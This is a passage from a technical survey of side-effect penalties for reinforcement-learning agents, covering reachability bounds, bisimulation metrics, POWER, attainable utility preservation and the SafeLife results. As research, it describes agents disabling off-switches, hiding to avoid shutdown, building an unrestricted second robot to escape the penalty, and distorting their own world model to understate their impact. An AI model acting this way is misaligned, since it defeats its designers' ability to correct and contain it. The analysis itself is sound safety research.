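&= \max_{f' \in \mathcal{F}(s')}\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{C}(s)}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f'-f\rVert_1
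\end{aligned}$$

Here $\lVert f'-f\rVert_1$ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of $f'$ and $f$. Each option from $s'$ has an L1 distance to the nearest mixture of options from $s$, and the worst-case gap is half the largest of these distances.

For given $f'$ and $f$, the worst reward function assigns a reward of 1 wherever $f'$ has more visits than $f$ and 0 elsewhere. The gap is then the sum of the positive differences. Because both distributions have the same sum, the positive and negative differences cancel, so the gap is half the L1 distance between them.

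The step from the first line to the second reverses the order of two choices. In the first line, the agent in $s$ knows the reward function before it picks $f$. In the second, it has to pick $f$ first, and an opponent then picks the reward function that is worst for that choice. Picking first can't help the agent, so the second line is at least as large as the first. The minimax theorem guarantees that they are equal if the payoff is linear in each choice and both sets of choices are closed, bounded and convex (a convex set contains every mixture of its elements). Reward functions between 0 and 1 form such a set, and so do the agent's options once we include mixtures.

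Without mixtures, the formula can overstate the worst-case gap. Suppose a robot in a lift ends up in one of two rooms with probability 1/2 each and stays there forever, while a robot in the corridor can choose the room. With $\gamma = 0.9$, starting in the lift gives 1 discounted visit to the lift and 4.5 to each room. Each of the corridor's two options gives 1 to the corridor and 9 to one room, so half the L1 distance between either option's distribution and the lift's is 5.5. Tossing a coin to choose the room reduces this to 1. The true worst-case gap is also 1, because choosing the room is never worse than getting a random one, so only the reward in the lift itself can make the lift more valuable than the corridor.

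*Algorithms for Game Metrics* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2008) uses the same exchange to compute how far apart two states are after one step of a game or an MDP. The computation also needs mixtures on only one side, because the largest distance over all mixtures from $s'$ always occurs at an unmixed option. So $f'$ can range over deterministic policies.

The formula gives the right answer in the earlier examples. If the agent can stay in $s'$, then starting there it can make all $1/(1-\gamma)$ of its visits to $s'$. An agent starting in $s$ can make at most $\rho(s;s')/(1-\gamma)$ visits to $s'$. Half the L1 distance is the difference between these two numbers, which equals the bound. In the example with two entrances, every option from the back has a counterpart from the front with the same visits after the first step. The two distributions differ by one visit to each entrance,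 so half the L1 distance is 1. No option from the front gives a smaller distance, because a robot that starts there never visits the back entrance.

For a robot in I compared with one in J, the calculation looks like this:

| Option from J | Visits to (I, J, B) | Nearest mixture from I | Half the L1 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in J | (0, 10, 0) | (1, 9, 0) | 1 |
| Go to I and stay | (9, 1, 0) | (9, 1, 0) | 0 |
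| Walk back and forth | (4.74, 5.26, 0) | (4.74, 5.26, 0) | 0 |
| Go to I and break the vase | (0.9, 1, 8.1) | (1, 1, 8) | 0.1 |

The worst-case gap is 1, the largest entry in the last column. The robot in I matches the second option exactly by staying in I with probability 8/9 and moving permanently to J with probability 1/9.

The one-way bound corresponds to matching an option by travelling to $s'$ first and then following the same policy. It is loose when the agent has a better way to match the option, as at the two entrances, or when the option includes many visits to states the agent passes through on the way to $s'$, as in the alternating rooms.

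The exact formula is less practical to compute than the bound. Finding the nearest mixture to one option is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently, but there can be very many options. With three actions in each of 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion stationary deterministic policies. The bound uses discounted reachability, which requires solving only one optimal value problem for each destination.

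Turner proves a simpler bound that also uses visit distributions. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is half the largest L1 distance between $f^{\pi,s}$ and $f^{\pi,s'}$ over all policies $\pi$. The bound holds because some policy is optimal from every state at once, so the same $\pi$ gives both optimal values. For the two entrances, Turner's bound gives the correct value of 1. For the two rooms it gives 10, because the policy that always stays put gives visit distributions that don't overlap. The robot in I could match the visits from J almost perfectly by moving there, but that would require a different policy.

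### Bisimulation metrics

Another way to bound a difference in value is to show that two states behave alike. Two states are bisimilar if each action has the same reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. Bisimilar states have the same optimal value, but a tiny change in one probability can stop two states from being bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup therefore replace this yes-or-no relation with a distance in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2004). They wanted to merge similar states to make large MDPs small enough to solve.

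Their distance satisfies

$$d(s,s') = \max_a\Big(c_R\,\big|R(s,a)-R(s',a)\big| + c_T\, K_d\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big)$$

where $c_R$ and $c_T$ are non-negative weights with a sum of at most 1, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The Kantorovich distance $K_d$ is the lowest cost of turning one probability distribution into the other, if moving a unit of probability from state $x$ to state $y$ costs $d(x,y)$. The definition is circular, since $d$ appears on both sides. Ferns and colleagues start with a distance of 0 between all states and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The distances rise towards the smallest solution, which is the one they use.

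Their theorem says that if $\gamma \le c_T$, then

$$c_R\,\big|V^*_R(s) - V^*_R(s')\big| \le d(s,s')$$

The printed theorem requires $\gamma < c_T$, but the proof also works when $\gamma = c_T$. The proof is by induction on the steps of value iteration. If the values at one iteration differ by at most $d/c_R$, then the expected values after one more step differ by at most the transport cost divided by $c_R$. Adding the difference in immediate reward gives the bound for the next iteration.

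Ferns and colleagues use the weights $c_R = 1-\gamma$ and $c_T = \gamma$ in their experiments. With these weights, the difference in value is at most $d(s,s')/(1-\gamma)$. Every action at either entrance leads to room I, so the transport cost is 0 and $d = (1-\gamma)\,|R(\text{front})-R(\text{back})|$. The bound is therefore $|R(\text{front})-R(\text{back})|$, which equals the difference in value.

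The result is very different for the two rooms. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 in J and 0 elsewhere. Staying put leaves one robot in I and the other in J, so

$$d(\text{I},\text{J}) \ge 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\, d(\text{I},\text{J})$$

This requires $d(\text{I},\text{J}) = 1$, the largest possible distance, which gives a bound of 10 on the difference in value. The true difference and the bound from reachability are both 1.

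The definition compares each action only with the action of the same name, so it cannot match "stay" in J with "move to J" in I. Chatterjee and colleagues remove this restriction by letting any mixture of actions in one state match an action in the other. Their simulation metric is one-way, like $G(s,s')$, and they prove that it bounds $1-\gamma$ times the difference in discounted value. But their distance is never smaller than the difference in present reward, so it also gives a bound of 10 here. Combining their matching rule with the weights of Ferns and colleagues would give a tighter bound. In J, the robot can stay or go to I, and a robot in I can match either move exactly. The one-way distance is then the weighted difference in reward, 0.1, and the bound is 1.

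A bisimulation metric is more useful when the reward function is known and the states behave alike, even if the agent can't travel between them. Reachability is more useful when the reward function is unknown, or when nearby states have very different rewards. Suppose there are two identical houses with identical rewards and no road between them. Corresponding rooms have a bisimulation distance of 0, so they have the same optimal value. Reachability gives only the ceiling of 10, because its bound must also hold for other reward functions. One of these could pay 1 in a room of one house and nothing in the other house, which would make the difference 10.

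### From the worst reward function to an average

A worst-case gap may come from a reward function that nobody would ever choose. One can instead draw the reward function at random from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and compare average optimal values. Turner and colleagues do this to define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They make two adjustments. They subtract the reward in the starting state, because the agent has no control over it, and they rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1:

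$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

The Bellman equation makes this easier to interpret. Let $W_R(s)$ be the optimal value that the agent can expect to have one step from now:

$$W_R(s) = \max_a \sum_x T(x\mid s,a)\,V^*_R(x) = \frac{V^*_R(s)-R(s)}{\gamma}$$

POWER is then the average of $(1-\gamma)W_R(s)$, which lies between 0 and 1 when rewards do.

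Suppose the rewards in the three states of the vase example are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In B, the robot gets whatever reward B happens to have, so POWER is 1/2. In I, it can move to the best of the three states in one step and stay there. POWER is therefore the expected maximum of three draws, 3/4. In J, the robot needs an extra step to reach B, so $(1-\gamma)W_R(\text{J})$ is the largest of $R(\text{J})$, $R(\text{I})$ and $(1-\gamma)R(\text{I})+\gamma R(\text{B})$. Averaging gives

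$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{J},\gamma) = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma+\gamma^2}{24}$$

or about 0.738 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Walking from I to J costs the robot 0.012 of POWER, while breaking the vase costs it 0.25.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes little when a move is easy to reverse. If $s$ and $s'$ can each reach the other in one step with probability 1, and all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, then

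$$\big|\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) - \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\big| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma)$$

It isn't enough to apply the bound on optimal value to the definition, because the subtracted rewards can also differ by up to $c-b$. A direct argument avoids this. Take rewards between 0 and 1. An agent in $s$ can move to $s'$, so one step from now it can have at least the value of $s'$:

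$$W_R(s) \ge V^*_R(s') = R(s') + \gamma W_R(s')$$

Since $R(s') \ge 0$ and $W_R(s') \le 1/(1-\gamma)$,

$$W_R(s') - W_R(s) \le (1-\gamma)\,W_R(s') \le 1$$

Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ and averaging over reward functions gives $\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma) - \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \le 1-\gamma$. Swapping the states in this argument gives the same bound in the other direction, and rescaling the rewards gives the factor $c-b$.

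The bound can't be improved in general. The theorem also covers distributions that put all their probability on one reward function. If that function assigns 1 to B and 0 to every other state, then I has a POWER of 1 and J has a POWER of 0.9, a difference of exactly $1-\gamma$.

For longer trips, suppose that the agent is sure to get from $s$ to $s'$ within $k$ steps. One step from now it will be at most $k-1$ steps away from $s'$, so $W_R(s) \ge \gamma^{k-1}V^*_R(s') \ge \gamma^k W_R(s')$. It follows that

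$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma) - \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \le (c-b)(1-\gamma^k)$$

If it is uncertain when or whether the agent will arrive, $\rho(s;s')$ replaces $\gamma^k$. A move can therefore lower POWER by at most $c-b$ times the unreachability of the state the agent left. If glue repairs the vase on one attempt in twenty and $\gamma = 0.99$, breaking the vase can lower POWER by at most 0.17 for any distribution of rewards between 0 and 1.

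If the agent can reach every state from every other with probability 1, discounted reachability approaches 1 as $\gamma$ does, so the bound on the difference in POWER shrinks to 0. Turner proves this in his thesis using long-run average rewards instead. In the vase example without glue, POWER in J rises to 3/4, the same as in I, but in B it stays at 1/2.

Two states can have similar POWER but very different optimal values under a particular reward function, because gains under some functions can cancel losses under others. Suppose the robot could break the vase in two ways, each leading to a different dead end. With independent uniform rewards, both dead ends have a POWER of 1/2. But their optimal values for $\gamma = 0.9$ differ by 3.3 on average, and by 10 if one has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0.

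## From 2019: penalizing actions that change attainable value

Gains and losses can't cancel if we take the absolute value of each difference before averaging. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does this for single actions. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed it for designers who expect to get the reward function wrong at first. It models design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct it once they see the result. A correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the equipment. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to do well on the corrected reward function, even though nobody has written it yet.

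The method compares Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the value of taking it now and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\sum_x T(x\mid s,a)\,V^*_R(x)$$

The designer chooses auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which need not include the correct one, and a no-op $\varnothing$, the action that stands for doing nothing. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

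$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

and the agent maximizes its task reward minus $\lambda$ times this penalty. The average is the 2020 version. The 2019 version takes the sum and divides it by a scale, usually the sum of the no-op's Q-values, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

In the vase example, suppose there are three auxiliary reward functions, each equal to 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. The robot is in room I, the no-op is to stay there, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

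| Auxiliary reward in | Change from walking to J | Change from breaking the vase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0.9 | 9 |
| J | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Average (the penalty) | 0.87 | 6 |

### From a bound on states to a bound on actions

When rewards depend only on the state, both Q-values contain the same $R(s)$, which cancels. If acting leads to state $s_a$ with certainty and doing nothing leads to $s_\varnothing$, then

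$$\big|Q^*_R(s,a) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)\big| = \gamma\,\big|V^*_R(s_a) - V^*_R(s_\varnothing)\big|$$

The two-way bound of 2020 limits the right-hand side. Let $k$ be the longer of the two travel times between $s_a$ and $s_\varnothing$. For auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) \le \frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^k)}{1-\gamma}$$

The limit holds for each auxiliary function separately, so it also holds for their average, whichever functions the designer picks. With $\gamma = 0.97$, the penalty for an action is at most 0.97 if the two outcomes are one step apart, 1.91 if they are two steps apart and 8.49 if they are ten steps apart. It never exceeds 32.3, however far apart they are. If the outcomes are random, the largest limit over all pairs of possible outcomes still holds, though it may be very loose.

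The one-way bounds imply that if doing nothing leaves the state as it is, as in the vase example, acting can raise a Q-value by at most $\gamma$, so any large change must be a loss. But sometimes doing nothing also leads to a change of state. If someone is about to switch the robot off, hiding can preserve up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of value that the robot would otherwise lose.

Turner and colleagues included gains in attainable value in the penalty because they wanted the designers to be able to stop the agent and correct it.

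### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- Options is the environment with the box that can get stuck in a corner.
- In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path, and the agent should not bump into them.
- In Correction, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch, which it should leave alone.
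- Offset is the environment with the vase on the conveyor belt, which the agent should rescue and then leave off the belt.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not block it.

The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters subtracted 2 from its score, but the agent never observed this penalty. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. Each of the 30 auxiliary reward functions gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent learned their Q-values by tabular Q-learning over 6,000 episodes, taking random actions in the first 4,000. The default settings were $\gamma = 0.996$ and $\lambda = 0.67$.

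The model-free version of AUP used the learned Q-values directly. The full version also used a perfect model of the environment. To evaluate an action, it simulated taking that action and then doing nothing until the ninth step. It then compared the auxiliary values at that step with those after doing nothing throughout. Three other versions each changed one design choice. In the table, "yes" means that the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

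| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, model-free | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
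| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, so it failed in the same two environments as the AUP versions with those features. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with their baseline and absolute differences. The table is therefore evidence for those two choices, but it doesn't show that random reward functions measure impact better than reachability does.

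The model-free agent's failure in Correction follows from the one-way bound. After one step of doing nothing, the agent still has time to disable the switch, so disabling it immediately gives an advantage of at most $\gamma$ under any auxiliary function. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an auxiliary function that gives 1 for every step the agent is on. They put the penalty at 1, but by the definition above it is 0, because an agent that disables the switch at the second step is also never off. Either value is far below the $1/(1-\gamma)$ that a comparison with shutdown would give. The simulated steps solve this because an agent that keeps doing nothing is eventually switched off.

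Low values of the discount rate $\gamma$ discouraged the model-free agent from moving at all, and performance in Options was best at about $\gamma = 0.996$. With $\gamma$ closer to 1, the auxiliary Q-values took more experience to learn. Reachability can explain why low values discouraged movement. If two outcomes are $k$ steps apart, their optimal values differ by a factor of at most $\gamma^{-k}$, so the scaled penalty of 2019 is at most $\gamma^{-k} - 1$. For a step to a neighbouring square, this bound is 0.4% with $\gamma = 0.996$ and 11% with $\gamma = 0.9$.

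The penalty for entering the goal is much larger. Entering ends the episode, after which every auxiliary value is 0, so the scaled penalty is 1 and the agent keeps only $1 - 0.67 = 0.33$ of its reward. If the agent must take nine ordinary steps first and $\gamma = 0.996$, the discounted penalties for these steps total at most 0.02, and the goal is worth 0.32. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalties can reach 0.46 and the goal is worth only 0.13, so the agent may do better by staying where it is. With $\lambda$ above 1, no agent entered the goal in any environment.

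### Does the penalty grow with irreversibility?

In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues write that AUP "theoretically applies penalty in proportion to irreversibility", and cite their proposition. The proposition supports only part of this claim. It guarantees that the penalty for an action is small if the agent can quickly get from either outcome to the other, but it gives no lower bound on the penalty for an action that the agent can't undo.

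The penalty for such an action can even be 0. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 in I and B and 0 in J. States I and B then both have a value of 10, so the penalty for breaking the vase is 0, while the penalty for walking to J, which is reversible, is 0.9.

A randomly chosen function can be almost as uninformative. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With probability 1/3, B has the highest reward of the three states. The robot's best plan from I is then to break the vase, and the penalty for doing so is $\gamma\,(R(\text{B})-R(\text{I}))$, which is at most 0.9, no more than the limit for a step between the two rooms.

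Averaging over several reward functions makes this much less likely. The probability that B has the highest reward under all of them is 1/3 for one function but 1/243 for five. With very many functions, the penalty is about 2.26 for breaking the vase and about 0.33 for walking to J. Turner and colleagues found in 2019 that five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect in Options. They had expected to need an enormous number if optimal values under different reward functions were unrelated, so they took this as evidence that the values are correlated.

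Even with many auxiliary functions, the penalty measures lost and gained value, not irreversibility as such. Reachability only limits how large these losses and gains can be. In the earlier example with two entrances, the robot can't get from one entrance to the other, but ending up at the wrong one lowers attainable value by at most $\gamma$ under any auxiliary function.

### A single learned reward in SafeLife

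The gridworlds had dozens of states, so the agent could store a Q-value for each one. For a harder test, Turner and colleagues used SafeLife, a game by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid come to life, survive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. A SafeLife agent moves through such a grid and can create or destroy cells. The levels have billions of possible states, and the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

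The agent earned rewards either for creating grey cells in marked areas (the "append" tasks) or for removing red cells (the "prune" task). Disturbing the green cells was the side effect and did not affect its reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells' positions at the end of an episode with the positions they would have had without the agent. A disturbed pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

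The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. Turner and colleagues used the recorded images to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and reconstructs it from the compressed version. Theirs compressed each image into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward because random rewards for individual states would be infeasible to learn in an environment this large. A second network then learned the auxiliary Q-values over a million steps. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its task with the penalty, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

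They compared this agent with four others. PPO and DQN are standard learning algorithms, used without a penalty. A variant of AUP replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the image's pixels. "Naive" received a penalty for every cell that differed from that cell's initial state. All the agents except DQN learned with PPO. They averaged the results over several random seeds on four sets of eight levels for each task, and tested the agents on the levels they had trained on.

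| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| append-still-easy | 28% | higher |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about equal |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | lower |
| append-spawn (new cells appear at random) | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects least in prune-still-easy, where it prevented only a quarter of PPO's. Naive prevented many more there but earned less reward. In three of the four tasks, nothing moves unless the agent interferes, so a penalty on any change is close to a direct penalty on disturbing green cells. In append-spawn, where the world changes by itself, Naive usually earned no reward at all. The paper gives contradictory results for the random pixel sum in this task. It describes it as doing extremely poorly, and then as matching AUP's reward with 48% fewer side effects than PPO.

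Turner and colleagues suggest that AUP earned more than Naive because it could move crates around and put them back with little penalty. This fits the bound. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty would be at most 0.19 for an action whose outcome is two steps from that of the no-op, with a ceiling of 3.2 for any action. But the bound doesn't strictly apply, because an autoencoder's output need not stay between 0 and 1 and the agent used a network's estimates instead of optimal values. Where cells appear at random, the agent also usually can't get from one outcome to the other exactly, so the only limit is the ceiling.

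Varying the settings in append-still-easy produced the most puzzling results. AUP had fewer side effects than PPO for every number of training levels, even with the worst setting. In this experiment, the default version earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half the side effects, a smaller reduction in side effects than in the main comparison. AUP did worse with four or eight auxiliary functions than with one, although more functions had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues say this surprised them and don't explain it.

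However, the decline provides little evidence about whether a more varied auxiliary set is better. According to the paper's description, the autoencoder still produced a single number when the number of functions changed. If so, the additional functions could only be copies or positive multiples of the first, each with its own network to estimate its Q-values. This doesn't explain the decline.

### Whose ability the penalty measures

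Auxiliary Q-values describe what the agent can achieve. Suppose the robot locks the door between rooms I and J and keeps the only key. The robot can still go back and forth with almost no delay, so the penalty is small, but a person in room I can no longer reach room J. The reachability bound doesn't measure that person's loss either, since it uses the robot's travel times.

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes how an agent could exploit this. In the example, the agent earns its task reward when any robot presses a blue button, and the only auxiliary reward comes from a red button. The agent builds a second robot and programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. Neither building the robot nor switching it on changes how quickly the agent can reach the red button, so neither is penalized. From then on, the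 agent takes the no-op at every step, which is never penalized, while the second robot presses the blue button.

Simulated future steps don't always prevent this. The second robot can be programmed to preserve the agent's auxiliary value while the agent follows the simulated plan, and to act freely once the agent deviates. If the simulated plan is the no-op, the agent can't deviate from it without risking a penalty. Armstrong argues that the second robot is then less restricted than the agent, because it must only avoid changing the auxiliary rewards, while the agent must avoid even gaining the ability to change them.

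One reply is to use more auxiliary functions. An added function might, for example, give a reward only while the second robot is still in pieces. If the agent can't stop the robot once it is running, activating it destroys all the value the agent could have obtained from this function. But that loss barely affects an average over a million functions. Armstrong accepts that a larger set imposes more constraints, but he expects a capable agent to find a way to satisfy them.

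Another reply is to include the task reward among the auxiliary functions. Doing nothing is one of the agent's policies, so whatever reward the second robot collects in the meantime counts towards the agent's optimal value for the task. If the robot makes the agent better off, this value has to rise at some point, and the agent is penalized for the increase. But ordinary progress on the task can raise the same value.

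Armstrong concludes that his argument weakens AUP more than relative reachability. An agent can use a second robot to gain more power than the penalty allows, but not to hide a loss of its own abilities, and relative reachability penalizes only losses. Naiff and Goel agree that the second robot doesn't break reachability measures directly. But they point out that gaining power does, because a powerful enough agent can change the world drastically and still be able to reach most states. They add that the agent doesn't need to build anything if it can persuade a person to act for it.

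A penalty based on absolute differences in other people's abilities would penalize the agent for helping anyone. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. It proposes a constraint on harm to the people affected, and lets the agent pursue its own objective only through actions that satisfy this constraint. The designers then have to define harm, a step AUP was meant to avoid.

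### Delayed effects

Comparing an action with a single no-op catches some delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building and can't catch it, the optimal value of every auxiliary function that depends on the vase falls immediately, because optimal value includes future reward. The comparison misses delayed effects that the agent could still prevent at the next step. Putting a vase on a conveyor belt incurs only a small penalty if the agent can take it off again, even if the agent never does.

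Simulating several steps of doing nothing makes the future breakage count immediately, but it can also penalize the agent for harm it would actually prevent. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of an agent that wants to jump in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. In the simulation, the agent takes off and then does nothing, so it can't prepare for its landing, and the penalty includes a crash that the real agent would avoid. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. In Armstrong's setting, though, this would amount to an inaction baseline starting when the second robot exists, with the looser restrictions described above.

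The comparison also gives the agent no reason to clean up after itself, as in the case of the open door and the wind. Lindner and colleagues propose that the agent should reverse the effects of actions that are only a means to its goal, such as opening the door to get to the shop, but preserve effects that result from completing the task, such as the vase being intact after its rescue from the belt. No existing baseline makes this distinction. For tasks with a clear goal, they suggest using a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching it, and protecting only those from reversal.

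Krakovna and colleagues had proposed the simpler solution of allowing all reversals but continuing to reward the agent as long as its task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the result might make the agent ignore its side effects. The reward would also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and some tasks are never complete.

### Penalties that add up

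AUP penalizes every step that differs from doing nothing, even if the agent ends up where it started. In the vase example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the three auxiliary functions from above, each move between the rooms has a penalty of 0.87. Twelve moves in a row have a total discounted penalty of more than 6, which is the penalty for breaking the vase. The penalty alone would therefore favour a shortcut that breaks the vase over a detour of twelve such moves. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the detour would have to be about 110 moves long for this to happen.

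Raising $\gamma$ is therefore the simplest reply, although the auxiliary values become harder to learn. The addition also has an advantage. If doing nothing leaves the state as it is and outcomes are certain, then for each auxiliary function the undiscounted changes along a path from $s_0$ to $s_m$ satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m-1}\gamma\,\big|V^*_{R_i}(s_{t+1}) - V^*_{R_i}(s_t)\big| \;\ge\; \gamma\,\big|V^*_{R_i}(s_m) - V^*_{R_i}(s_0)\big|$$

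by the triangle inequality. So an agent can't avoid the penalty by dividing a large change into many small ones. This is true only for the auxiliary functions, and only in a world that stays still when the agent does.

The problem is worse in chaotic environments, where any action leads to a different future. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent will then either do nothing or, with a lower $\lambda$, cause real damage that the penalty doesn't distinguish from harmless changes such as different weather. The problem grows as the agent gets better at predicting consequences, because it can foresee more of the differences. One idea they consider promising, from earlier work by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, is to compare the probabilities of future states with and without the action, averaged over all outside disturbances, instead of comparing two specific futures.

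### Future tasks and the starting state

The most direct way to use the reachability bound is to require that the agent can always return to its starting state, but this is often impossible. AUP does not require this, because it compares each action with doing nothing in the current state. But it does not generally limit the loss under a reward function outside the auxiliary set.

The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues replaces the single starting state with many possible goals. Its extra reward is calculated as if the current task ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and a randomly chosen state then becomes the new goal. If the starting state is the only possible goal, the extra reward becomes a reward for reversibility. Krakovna and colleagues include only tasks with a single goal state because, they argue, an agent that can still do many simple tasks can usually do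 combinations of them.

To remove the incentive to interfere with events, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents travel to the new goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. If their travel times are $N$ and $N'$, the reward for the goal is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N,N')}\big]$$

The agent therefore gains nothing from being able to reach a goal earlier than the agent that did nothing. In the vase example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a second robot that has stayed in I, the average over the three goals is 0.93 if the first robot is also in I, 0.87 if it is in J and 0.30 if it has broken the vase. The second and third averages are lower than the first by 0.063 and 0.633, which are the relative reachability penalties.

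The proof that this reward never encourages interference covers only deterministic environments, and the result can fail in random ones. Suppose that J is the only possible future goal and that the door between the rooms opens on half of all attempts, independently for the two robots. If both robots are in I, the reward depends on the slower of the two, and its expected value is about 0.77. If the first robot is already in J, only the second robot's delay matters, and the expected reward is about 0.82. The first robot therefore has a reason to leave I even though it has no task. If the door always opened, the reward would be 0.9 in both cases.

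### Impact, harm and the weight of the penalty

All these methods penalize a change whether it is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller receives a penalty for the total mass of its waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too. AUP can in principle distinguish good changes from bad ones if the auxiliary functions reflect what people value, but the designers then face the original problem of writing such functions correctly.

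Naiff and Goel give a more extreme example from Armstrong. An agent calculates that its actions will slightly shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that any useful measure needs some information about what people care about. They still think impact may be easier to specify than value, since people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a major event.

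Naiff and Goel also point out that an agent computes its impact with its own model of the world. This applies to the reachability bound too. An agent that wrongly believes it can repair a vase will calculate a short path back to the intact vase, and therefore a small penalty. Naiff and Goel worry that the agent might have an incentive to change its model, because a false belief that its impact is low would free it to pursue its task. They found little research on this problem.

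*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing (the stepwise no-op baseline) and penalizes only negative effects. This leaves the agent free to make improvements, but ignoring gains also led one version of AUP to disable the off-switch in Correction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the literature on side effects uses doing nothing as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard of good performance. A penalty of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the outcome is acceptable.

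The designer also has to choose $\lambda$. A common suggestion is to start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent completes its task. Lindner and colleagues note that the useful range may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from inaction to harmful behaviour. In SafeLife, raising the final value of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

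Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust $\lambda$ during use. After each action they observe a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and set

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable average loss and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty gets heavier after harmful actions and lighter after harmless ones. They prove that the long-run average loss doesn't exceed $\alpha$, provided that the agent becomes safe enough when $\lambda$ stays high. A high $\lambda$ makes it choose the baseline action, so the baseline itself has to be safe. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations came close to the target.

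Their penalty has the same form as AUP's, but it replaces the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. The method can therefore be used on systems that have no well-defined states or auxiliary rewards, but the penalty loses its connection with travel time. The reachability bound holds because an optimal value includes the option of going back, and an overseer's score might not reflect that option.

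## From 2020: value spans and learned travel distances

Learning theorists also use the link between travel and value to work out how much data an agent needs. They often assume that the agent knows the reward function but has to learn the transition probabilities. To choose between actions, the agent must estimate the expected optimal value of the next state from a sample of next states. Adding a constant to every state's value doesn't make this harder, so the difficulty depends on the span of the optimal values. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, guarantees a given accuracy with a number of samples that grows with the square of the span. In general, the span is bounded only by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which rises as the agent looks further ahead.

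### A limit on the span of discounted values

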